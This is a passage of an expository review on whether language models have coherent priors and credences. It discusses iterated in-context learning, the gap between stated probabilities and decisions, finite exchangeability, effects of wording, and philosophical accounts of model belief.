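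Zhao and colleagues found that models sampled poorly when given the name of a distribution, and models also sample poorly in simpler tasks. *Failure to Mix* (2025) asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. As the requested probability rose, every model switched abruptly from one answer to the other. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that a model could usually recognise which coin had produced 100 flips but could not produce flips with the right frequencies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap, and post-training may contribute to it by favouring the highest-scoring answer. The order in which options are listed can also affect the choice. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, models asked to pick at random from five game controls seemed to prefer "up", but tended to pick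 "left" and "right" after the researchers reordered the list.

In an analysis by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, cited in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), stated distributions estimated human opinion better than either token probabilities or strings of sampled answers. But a model can accurately state how opinions are distributed without using that distribution as a prior in its own inferences.

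### How iterated in-context learning works

Psychologists developed iterated learning partly to find people's priors without asking for them. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted it to GPT-4. For men's lifespans, it works like this:

1. The researchers tell the model a man's current age and ask what age he will reach.
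2. A program draws a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan.
3. The researchers put the new age in a fresh prompt, and the cycle repeats.

Unlike predictive resampling, which keeps all the earlier data in the prompt, this method shows the model only the latest data.

An example with two hypotheses shows why the answers can reveal a prior. Suppose a model gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, and a signal appears with probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of A is 0.72/0.78, or 0.923, after a signal and 0.08/0.22, or 0.364, after no signal. If the model samples its answer from this posterior, the probability that its next answer is A depends on its last answer:

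after A: 0.9 × 0.923 + 0.1 × 0.364 = 0.867

after B: 0.3 × 0.923 + 0.7 × 0.364 = 0.531

In the long run, the chain must leave A as often as it returns. If s is the share of answers that are A, then s × 0.133 = (1 − s) × 0.531, which gives s = 0.8, the model's prior probability of A. The starting point soon stops mattering. A chain that starts at B has a 53% chance of being at A after one round, 71% after two and 77% after three.

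The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses. If a hypothesis comes from the prior and the data come from that hypothesis, replacing the hypothesis with a draw from the posterior leaves the joint distribution of hypothesis and data unchanged. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

The result depends on the model sampling its answers. With any prior on A between 25% and 87.5%, a model that always gave the more probable hypothesis would answer A after a signal and B after no signal. Its chain would spend 75% of its time at A for every prior in that range.

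### The priors recovered from GPT-4

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. Their most careful check concerned causal strength. In each round, GPT-4 was told how many DNA fragments had switched on a gene with and without a certain protein, and estimated how strongly the protein and other causes affected the gene. Zhu and Griffiths then collected new judgements from GPT-4 for different numbers of fragments and tried to predict them using Bayesian models with three priors. One of these, the "sparse and strong" prior from research on people, favours a few powerful causes.

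| Prior | Protein switches gene on: correlation, typical error | Protein switches gene off: correlation, typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.85, 0.21 | 0.72, 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.79, 0.25 | 0.68, 0.29 |
| Recovered from the chains | 0.86, 0.19 | 0.79, 0.27 |

The recovered prior did best on three of the four measures, but its advantage over the uniform prior was small, and its typical error of 0.19 or more is large on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are modest evidence that the chains found something GPT-4 uses.

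For coins, most of the recovered prior was close to 0% or 100% heads, as in experiments on people. For six everyday quantities, including film lengths and cake baking times, the peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched those of human priors. GPT-4 predicted the reigns of pharaohs more accurately than people, who overestimate them. Zhu and Griffiths made these comparisons by eye because the human data were available only as published graphs. A match doesn't validate the method, because any two respondents who answer each prompt similarly will produce similar chains, whether or not they follow Bayes' rule.

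They also applied the method to events for which nobody knows the human prior. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. For superhuman AI, each prompt gave a year for human-level AI, the model predicted when superhuman AI would follow, and the program then drew a new year for human-level AI between 2024 and the predicted year. A model that added nine and a half years to whatever date it was given would also produce a median of 2042, without using any information about when either event will happen.

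### Chains that settle on a false prior

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation for the coin result. In each round, the model sees the results of ten flips and predicts the number of heads in 100. If the model just scales up the observed proportion, so that three heads in ten become 30 in 100, the proportion wanders at random until a round produces ten heads or none, after which it can never change. Of the chains that start with three heads, 30% would end at all heads and 70% at all tails, so the model would seem to have a prior that favors completely biased coins.

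In this case, the final distribution depends on the starting point, whereas a chain of samples from a posterior forgets where it started. Cui and Yu therefore ran chains from different starting points on six models:

- GPT-4o mini's chains followed the scaling rule, with a different distribution for each starting point.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same distribution from every start. It was centred on 50% heads for the two Claude models and leaned towards few heads for Llama.
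- GPT-4o's chains almost all ended at 100% heads, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck there. Gemma 2 2B avoided the opposite extreme.

On lifespans, the starting point stopped affecting the answers of all six models. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, so its coin result could reflect either a real prior or a false one. Comparing the chains that Zhu and Griffiths started at 30%, 50% and 70% heads would help to determine which.

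A chain can stop depending on its starting value even if the model isn't sampling from a posterior. Suppose a model always answers with Laplace's rule, which gives the posterior mean under a uniform prior. Its chain also stops depending on the start, and its answers form a hump around 50% heads with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, compared with 29 for the uniform prior. The Claude models' humps could therefore come from a flatter prior combined with a tendency to give one best estimate, which is a natural response to a request for a single number.

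A mismatch between the program's likelihood and the model's can also distort the result. The lifespan program is equally likely to draw any age up to the predicted lifespan, so any age up to 40 is half as likely for a man who lives to 80 as for one who lives to 40. But the prompt asks about a random man of a certain age, and the sensible way to answer is to consider all men who survive to that age, without giving less weight to those who live longer. If half of all men died at 40 and half at 80, a model with this prior that sampled its answers in the sensible way would produce a chain in which the answer is 80 two thirds of the time rather than half.

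### Do stated beliefs match decisions?

*Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' stated probabilities with their choices on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in infants. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on 200 cases per task with five repetitions. Each model stated the probability of the condition in response to one prompt, and gave a diagnosis or declined to decide in response to another.

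If a model's stated probability is the belief it acts on, then once we know that probability, the patient's true condition should not help us predict the model's decision. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% probability of heart disease but diagnoses it more often in those who have it. Its decisions must then draw on information that the stated probability leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found statistically significant evidence of this in all 16 combinations of model and task. The effect was often small. Knowing the true condition improved predictions of the model's decisions by less than 5% in nine combinations, but the improvement reached 23% for DeepSeek R1 on fever.

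As the stated probability rose, "yes" should have become more common relative to "no". Fifteen of the 16 combinations showed no significant violations of this pattern. In the other, Llama on diabetes, half of the comparisons violated it.

Yamin and colleagues also changed how they asked for the probability. Some prompts told the model that they would score it by squared error or by absolute error, and others told it to use proper Bayesian reasoning. This table shows the typical change from the standard prompt, averaged over the four tasks, alongside the spread of answers when the same prompt was repeated:

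| Model | Spread on repetition | Squared error | Absolute error | Bayesian reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

For every model except Llama, mentioning a scoring rule changed the answers about as much as repeating the question did. This stability is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models responded rationally to the rules. Under absolute error, a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely minimises the expected penalty by answering 100%, so a model minimising its expected penalty would have changed its answers a lot.

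The instruction to reason as a Bayesian told the model to start from how common the condition is in the population and then update on the evidence. It changed every model's answers more than the scoring rules did. If the models had already been doing this calculation, the instruction should have made little difference.

### One number for sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 separate questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease screening, the social deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions required a probability or a rating, and others a decision or a bet. They then estimated a single hidden degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

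For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together. Weaker models did much worse, and they often needed a higher degree of belief to take an action when the prompt called it a bet, even though the odds implied the same threshold. The strongest models showed little of this framing effect.

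These results are good evidence that stated probabilities and decisions agree in strong models. But each case involves only one proposition, so a model could do well even if its probabilities for an event and its negation summed to 1.3. Yamin and colleagues tested coherence more directly, by checking whether a model's probability that a patient has a disease equalled the weighted average of its probabilities of disease given each possible value of another attribute, such as a symptom. The language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and the models with the most consistent decisions were not reliably the most coherent.

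The answer can also depend on when the researcher asks. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case before stating a probability, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which reasoning the model happened to write. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a secret number from a list of ten and answer yes-or-no questions about it. When they checked the number after each question, in a side conversation kept out of the main game, GPT-4o's number had changed 43% of the time.

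### The circularity problem

Zhu and Griffiths state that their method assumes a model answers from a Bayesian posterior, and they cite the theory of Xie and colleagues in support. Nearly any way of answering produces a chain that settles on some distribution, so settling is not evidence for the assumption. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) likewise notes that chains converge to the prior if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, and that non-Bayesian learners can show similar dynamics. A recovered prior therefore can't be used to show that the model is Bayesian, because the method for recovering it already assumes this.

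Ku and colleagues argue that Bayesian models are useful even for systems that only roughly approximate Bayesian inference, because the deviations show what needs another explanation. This justifies using a recovered prior to summarize a language model's answers, but not claiming that the language model has that prior.

A recovered prior becomes evidence when it predicts something that could have turned out false. In the example with hypotheses A and B, the odds on A are 12 to 1 after a signal and 4 to 7 after no signal. The first odds are 21 times the second, and Bayes' rule requires this ratio whatever the prior is. Researchers could check this ratio without running a chain, by asking the model many times after each result.

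Researchers could also change the strength of the evidence. If the signal had probability 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B, a model that sampled from its posterior would still spend 80% of its time at A, while the model that always gives the more probable hypothesis would go from 75% to 100%. Agreement between chains with different kinds of evidence would therefore count in favour of a real prior, whereas a fixed habit of answering could also produce agreement if the evidence were the same.

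Agreement between methods is evidence of a coherent prior only if the methods could have disagreed. Repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 must match the token probabilities of complete answers, apart from chance. A stated distribution and a later choice in the same chat may match because the stated numbers are still in the model's context. Stronger evidence would be a prior stated in one chat that predicted the model's answers to evidence of varying strength in other chats, and did so better than simple rules such as copying the observed frequency. *AutoElicit* (2024) sets out part of such a test, which is to estimate the prior implied by a model's in-context predictions and compare it with the prior the model states. Researchers would have to run the test on base models to link the prior to pretraining, but Zhu and Griffiths, Cui and Yu, and Yamin and colleagues all used post-trained models.

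## Is "the model's prior" a well-defined object?

Methods of measuring a model's prior can disagree because some are inaccurate or because the model has no single prior. To find out which, we have to check, for each sense of "prior", whether such a prior exists, whether a model has only one, and whether it explains any of the model's behaviour.

### The string distribution

The string distribution is easy to define. We can build one from any next-token model with the chain rule, and it is unique once we fix the weights, sampling settings and tokenization. A commercial product may still have several. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that some systems switch between a standard model and a reasoning model within one conversation, and each model has its own string distribution.

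It also explains some behaviour. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but 13% when it was an improbable string of words. Suppose the model decodes imperfectly, so that a coded message favours the right answer over a similar rival by only 20 to 1. If the rival is 100 times as common in text, then by Bayes' rule it is 5 times as probable as the right answer. The prior in this explanation is the probability of a sentence as text. It is weak evidence about facts, since a false sentence can be very common.

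### Task priors and finite prompts

For an infinite exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that exactly one prior fits the forecasts. Prompts are finite, which weakens the guarantee in two ways.

First, the prior may not be unique. If θ is a coin's chance of heads, the probability of n heads in a row is the average of θⁿ under the prior. Forecasts for up to n tosses therefore determine only the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, and many priors share those averages. For example, a uniform prior and an even split between two coins, with 78.9% and 21.1% chances of heads, agree on the probability of every sequence of up to three tosses, including 0.25 for HHH and 0.083 for HHT. They first differ on the fourth toss. After HHH, the probability of heads is 80% under the uniform prior and 77.8% under the two-coin prior. With ten well-chosen coins, the agreement with the uniform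 prior extends to 19 tosses. Short prompts therefore can't distinguish a prior over ten coins from one over infinitely many, although at that length the difference doesn't affect the model's forecasts.

Second, a prior may fit only approximately. A forecaster might be certain that 100 tosses will contain exactly 50 heads and consider every order equally likely. Like the forecasts of someone certain of exactly one head in two tosses, these are exchangeable, but no prior produces them exactly. A fair coin comes very close over a few tosses: the forecaster gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.2475, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. Over all 100 tosses the match is poor, because a fair coin has only an 8% chance of landing heads exactly 50 times.

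Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that this pattern is general. If a sequence of n coin tosses is exchangeable, some prior gives every event in the first k tosses a probability within 4k/n of its actual probability. For the first ten tosses of 4,000, that is one percentage point. The bound assumes exact exchangeability, which language models often violate, so a language model's task prior is an approximation for that reason as well as because the prompt is finite.

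A task prior also depends on what counts as one item. In a list of coin-toss pairs where each pair is either HT or TH, the single tosses are not exchangeable, since HTTH can occur and HHTT can't, but the pairs may well be. If they are, the forecaster has a prior over the share of HT pairs but not over a coin's chance of heads. Wu discusses a similar example from Hume, a die with one mark on four faces and another on two. Giving the faces equal chances gives the marks chances of 2/3 and 1/3, but someone who started from the marks might have given them equal chances. In a prompt, the items could be tokens, lines, question-and-answer pairs or whole messages, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

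### When wording is evidence

The hardest dispute is about how to interpret a model's answers when they change with the wording of a question. The answers may be inconsistent. But the wording could also be evidence about who is writing and why, in which case the different answers could both be correct.

Adding numbers to the bakery example shows how one prior can produce both answers. The bakery's lights are on half the time.

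| | Lights on | Lights off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the bakery is open | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that a person asks "Is it open?" | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that a person asks "Is it closed?" | 20% | 70% |

A forecaster who sees only the question should infer something about the lights from its wording. After "Is it open?", the probability that the bakery is open is 71%. After "Is it closed?", the probability that it is closed is 64%. These probabilities add up to 135%, yet both follow from a single distribution in which the bakery is open 55% of the time. A trader couldn't exploit the forecaster by asking both questions, because a forecaster who knew that the trader would always ask both would learn nothing from either.

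A changed answer therefore doesn't show incoherence unless the wording carries no information. Researchers could arrange this in several ways:

- They could put the hidden fact in the prompt. If the prompt states that the lights are on, both questions should imply a 90% chance that the bakery is open.
- They could state in the prompt that a program chose the wording at random. Both questions should then imply 55%.
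- They could compare the change with the model's own probabilities for the two questions. In the example, the odds that the bakery is open are 4.4 times as high after the first question as after the second. To justify this, the first question, relative to the second, must be 4.4 times as probable when the bakery is open as when it is closed. A base model's probabilities for the questions can be read directly, after a text that makes clear whether the bakery is open.

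If the answers still differ when the wording carries no information, the difference is an error. A model could also fail because it ignores the added statement, much as base models mostly ignored a stated bias in the coin experiments. The test therefore needs a control in which a similar statement should change the answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the related point that a constant output would seem perfectly stable. In its experiments, ordinary paraphrases left the estimates largely stable, and removing relevant evidence made them clearly worse. But placing the evidence before the definitions of the possible states also disturbed the estimates, even though the order carries almost no information about the answer.

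Training a small model from scratch would be a cleaner test. Researchers could write one corpus in which the wording depends on the situation and another in which it doesn't, and compute the correct answer for each. If wording changed the answers of a model trained on the second corpus, that would be an error.

### The same coin in two forms

A recent experiment with existing models comes close to this test. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models (8 to 397 billion weights) the same coin tosses, either as a full record or as a count of heads and tails. The prompt described each version as complete. Any prior over independent tosses implies the same forecasts from either version.

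The researchers measured how firmly a model held its estimate by adding m new tosses. Let a be the effect of the old proportion of heads on the final estimate, and S the effect of the new proportion. The weight of the old belief is then

w = m × a / S

For a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen 64 tosses and then sees 16 more, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64, the number of earlier tosses. In the nine models, 64 tosses had a weight between 20 and 53 when given as a record and between 9 and 151 when given as a count.

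These differences matter even if the current estimates agree. Suppose a model's estimate is 50% and 12 of 16 new tosses are heads. The estimate should rise to about 55% with a weight of 64. It would rise to 66% with a weight of 9 and to only 52% with a weight of 151. The largest models' weights were no closer to 64 than those of the smallest.

The difference between the two forms apparently came from the models' failure to process the tosses properly. The form could also have been evidence about the writer, since someone who summarises might be hiding a change in the coin partway through, but two results make this unlikely as a general explanation. First, when Li and colleagues matched the two forms on their current estimates, new tosses moved the estimates apart in five of the six models they ran on their own computers, but not always in the same direction. If the form were real evidence,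 models trained on broadly similar text should mostly agree on the direction of its effect. Second, when a reasoning step first wrote the counts into the context, the weight was between 58 and 67 for both forms, even though the original form, with any evidence it carried about the writer, was still in the prompt.

The models' answers also depended on the question at the end of the prompt. The researchers compared the probability a model assigned to heads as the next item with the number of heads it said to expect in 100 tosses. Llama-3.1-8B's next-item probability followed a record of 64 tosses fairly closely, with a slope of 0.74 where 1 would be a perfect match, but almost ignored a stated rate, with a slope of 0.01. The three smallest models' estimates for 100 tosses did nearly the reverse, following stated rates and instructions with slopes of at least 0.5 and the record with slopes of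 0.02 to 0.32. A Bayesian would derive both answers from the same posterior. For these models, "the prior over the coin" is ambiguous until we specify the form of the evidence and the question.

### The model or the context?

If a model gives different answers in different contexts, we also have to ask whose beliefs those answers express. Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. The agent of the model would have one set of beliefs behind its answers to separate prompts, so contradictions between those answers count against it. The agent of a context exists for only one conversation and can stay consistent within it.

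Goldstein compares this with resolute choice, a theory in which people with inconsistent preferences stick to whatever they chose first. But it is hard to call the result a prior, because the first answer in a conversation may be a random draw, which is not evidence about the world. Sticking to that answer is closer to keeping a commitment than to holding a belief based on evidence.

Philosophers who look for a mind in these systems also tend to associate it with a conversation rather than with the model as a whole. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar view, in which beliefs belong to the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware. They also take seriously two views based on personas, the characters that a model adopts, such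 as a helpful assistant. Jonathan Birch considers such characters illusions because several models may help produce one. Keeling and Street (2026) reject his view in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers dismisses the model as the believer partly because a model does not change during a conversation. This counts against treating the model as a believer, but a prior should stay the same while the posterior changes. So it is reasonable to attribute a task prior to the weights and to attribute credences to a conversation.

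Experiments give some support to this division. Li and colleagues argue that a model carries forward an answer without the evidence behind it, then uses the text in its context to work out again how much weight to give that answer. To test this, they added a direction to the internal activity of two 8-billion-parameter models, giving each the estimate that a different record of tosses would have produced. Sixteen new tosses removed the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found conversations that made models reverse or suspend very basic commitments, though some newer models resisted for longer. The weights still matter. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and found that a model's answers after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict its decisions after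 another, though they were better at predicting decisions that followed the same reasoning.

### A family of priors

One way to accommodate all this is to give a model a family of priors, one for each context. If c is the context and e the evidence in the prompt, the forecast for x is

P(x | c, e) = Σ π_c(θ | e) × p(x | θ, e)

where θ is the hidden source, π_c is the prior for that context, and π_c(θ | e) is what Bayes' rule makes of it after the evidence. A prompt written as a weather report could have one prior over tomorrow's weather, and the opening of a ghost story another. Both could be excellent priors for predicting text.

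We can always combine such a family into one overall prior. If a model gives rain a probability of 30% in one context and 90% in another, weighting the contexts equally gives an overall prior probability of 60%, and conditioning on the context returns it to 30% or 90%. Other weights could give any overall figure between 30% and 90%. Since this works for any family, claiming that an overall prior exists is as empty as claiming that some prior lies behind any set of forecasts.

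The family itself is equally empty if every prompt, or every form of the same evidence, can have its own prior, because it then only lists the model's answers. It becomes a testable hypothesis when many prompts have to share a prior. For example, the claim might be that a model has the same prior in every prompt that asks for a weather forecast, whatever the wording and whether the evidence comes as a list or a summary. Researchers could estimate the prior from some of these prompts and test it on the rest. The results of Li and colleagues count against such a claim for coins, at least without written reasoning, because a record and its summary would need separate priors.

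### Do measurements track credences?

Another problem is that language models may not have credences. Keeling and Street argued in 2024 that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, as a claim about mental states that help to cause behaviour. They think it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. For instance, probes can predict from a network's internal activity whether a statement is true, but this doesn't show that the network uses the information as a belief or represents degrees of confidence.

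Keeling and Street also argue that the usual measurements could be wrong even if credences exist. A percentage that a model writes is one random draw from many it could have written. Counting answers over many trials reduces this problem, but the counts depend on the sampling method. If the software considers only the few most probable tokens, almost any model will look certain. Keeling and Street point out that even when we sample from the model's full, unmodified probabilities, we have no reason to think the resulting frequencies are degrees of belief. We also have no reason to think this of token probabilities, and there is no obvious rule for combining the probability of "Yes" with that of a reply such as "probably".

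The evidence has improved since then. Smolin and Wilder found that a single number predicts many of a strong model's decisions, so it is useful to treat the model as if it had a credence. Using two numbers instead didn't detectably improve their predictions. This doesn't settle Keeling and Street's question, because a useful summary of behaviour may not be one of its causes. The experiments that changed beliefs about flight preferences inside a fine-tuned model come closer to settling it, but they cover only one narrow task. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but inconclusive evidence that they have the stable dispositions to act that belief requires. They also raise the possibility that it is indeterminate whether our concepts of mind apply to such systems.

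Wu adds a distinction from Hume between belief and supposition. A person can work out what follows from a premise without believing the premise, and a language model can likewise predict what a flat-earther would write next. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of belief.

### Which models ought to be coherent?

Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic about credences. They define a credence as the share of yes-like replies among yes-like and no-like ones, which gives any model a number for any proposition. In the November 2025 revision of their paper, they argue that this number is a strength of belief only in some models, because a belief has to aim at truth. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that I am a chef when I am not. The internal states of a purely pretrained model serve to predict text, and even an accurate model of the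 world inside it would be there only because it helps with prediction.

Hofweber and colleagues therefore call purely pretrained models "arational", meaning that norms of coherence don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a toaster. They say the norms do apply to a model if its developers fine-tune it for truthfulness, connect it to the world through something like perception, or deliberately choose truthful text for its training. They also acknowledge that human ratings may not tie a model closely enough to the truth, because raters reward what they think is true.

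For a model that does aim at truth, they use the philosopher James Joyce's argument from accuracy. The earlier example had credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather. One measure of their inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between them and the truth.

| Credences in rain and dry weather | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
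| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent credences are more accurate whatever the weather. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible outcome. This argument doesn't involve bets, so it applies to models that never bet, but it gives no reason for coherence in a model whose only aim is to predict what people write.

Present chat models are expected both to aim at truth and to reproduce their training text faithfully, so one that contradicts itself may be failing at truth or faithfully reproducing contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to separate these two explanations by pretraining models on partly synthetic text whose coherence the researchers control. They report that in related work, a model's probabilities seemed to track the degree of incoherence in its training data, and they take this as a sign that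 norms of rationality have some effect on the model. But the log-loss argument implies the same result for any good text predictor, so the result seems better evidence of faithful learning than of norms of rationality.

They also deny that the norm of Bayesian updating applies to present language models, arguing that it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. This argument is less convincing, because they count what humans learn from other people through communication as evidence, and a prompt containing a patient's test results gives a model something very similar.

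Hofweber and colleagues' position doesn't affect most of the debate about task priors. A base model can have a task prior without having beliefs. A failed martingale test can also show that the model's forecasts don't come from a prior over independent draws, even if nothing requires them to.

### A prior as a description of the problem

The Bayesian account may be useful even if a model has no inner prior, just as aerodynamics explains much about the shape of a wing though birds don't solve its equations. Ku and colleagues adopt a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who explained information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps that approximate this solution. The implementation level describes how the physical system carries them out,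 which in a neural network means how the units and weights do so.

At the computational level, a prior is the part of the problem description that specifies what an ideal predictor would assume, given the training text. If a network's forecasts resemble the ideal predictor's, the prior helps to explain them, regardless of how the network computes them. In the regression experiments, for example, a Gaussian prior summarised the forecasts of networks trained on many tasks, without anyone having to find a Gaussian distribution in the weights.

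Ku and colleagues also borrow a distinction from cognitive science between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what a system does on a particular occasion). A model that fails with one phrasing of a question may still have the ability. The coin results of Li and colleagues fit this description well, since the models that gave a record the wrong weight could give it nearly the right weight after counting.

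If this approach counts every success as competence and every failure as performance, no result could count against the Bayesian account. Researchers can avoid this by predicting the failures as well. For example, if models mishandle records because they count badly, errors in a written count should carry over to the final estimate, and Li and colleagues found that they did. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) recommends a similar flexibility about explanations and holds that some behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms. Its recommendation draws on social scientists who have had to interpret puzzling behaviour in other cultures.

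### Which uses of the phrase survive?

"The model's prior" is a safe phrase for the string distribution if we name the model and its settings. It is also reasonable shorthand for a task prior in experiments with a stated set of hypotheses. For instance, we can say that a network behaves as if it had a Gaussian prior. This is a claim about the network's forecasts, so new forecasts can refute it.

The phrase also helps distinguish kinds of uncertainty that a forecast alone can't separate. After one head in two tosses and after 20 heads in 40, a Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts heads with a probability of 50%. In the first case, much of the uncertainty is about the coin, and another head would raise the forecast to 60%. In the second, nearly all of it is about the next toss, and another head would raise the forecast only to 51%. Anyone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know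 which case they are in. A language model can help with this decision only if new data would change its beliefs by about the same amount when the earlier evidence is presented in a different form. Researchers can check this by adding the same new data to each version of the evidence and comparing how much the forecasts change.

Other uses of the term "prior" are unjustified. "The model's prior probability of rain is 30%" is incomplete unless it specifies a prompt or the figure stays near 30% across a wide range of prompts. We can't explain an answer by citing a prior that we inferred from the same answer. The mixture of sources in the training text is not necessarily the model's prior either, because networks trained on the same list of tasks can behave as if they had different priors.

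If someone writes that a model labeled a patient healthy "because of its prior", they could mean that healthy patients are common in its training text, that it gave disease a low probability before receiving the test results, or that "healthy" is a likely word in that position. These claims need different evidence. A researcher could test the second by asking the model for a probability without the results, and the third by replacing the label "healthy" with a rarer synonym.
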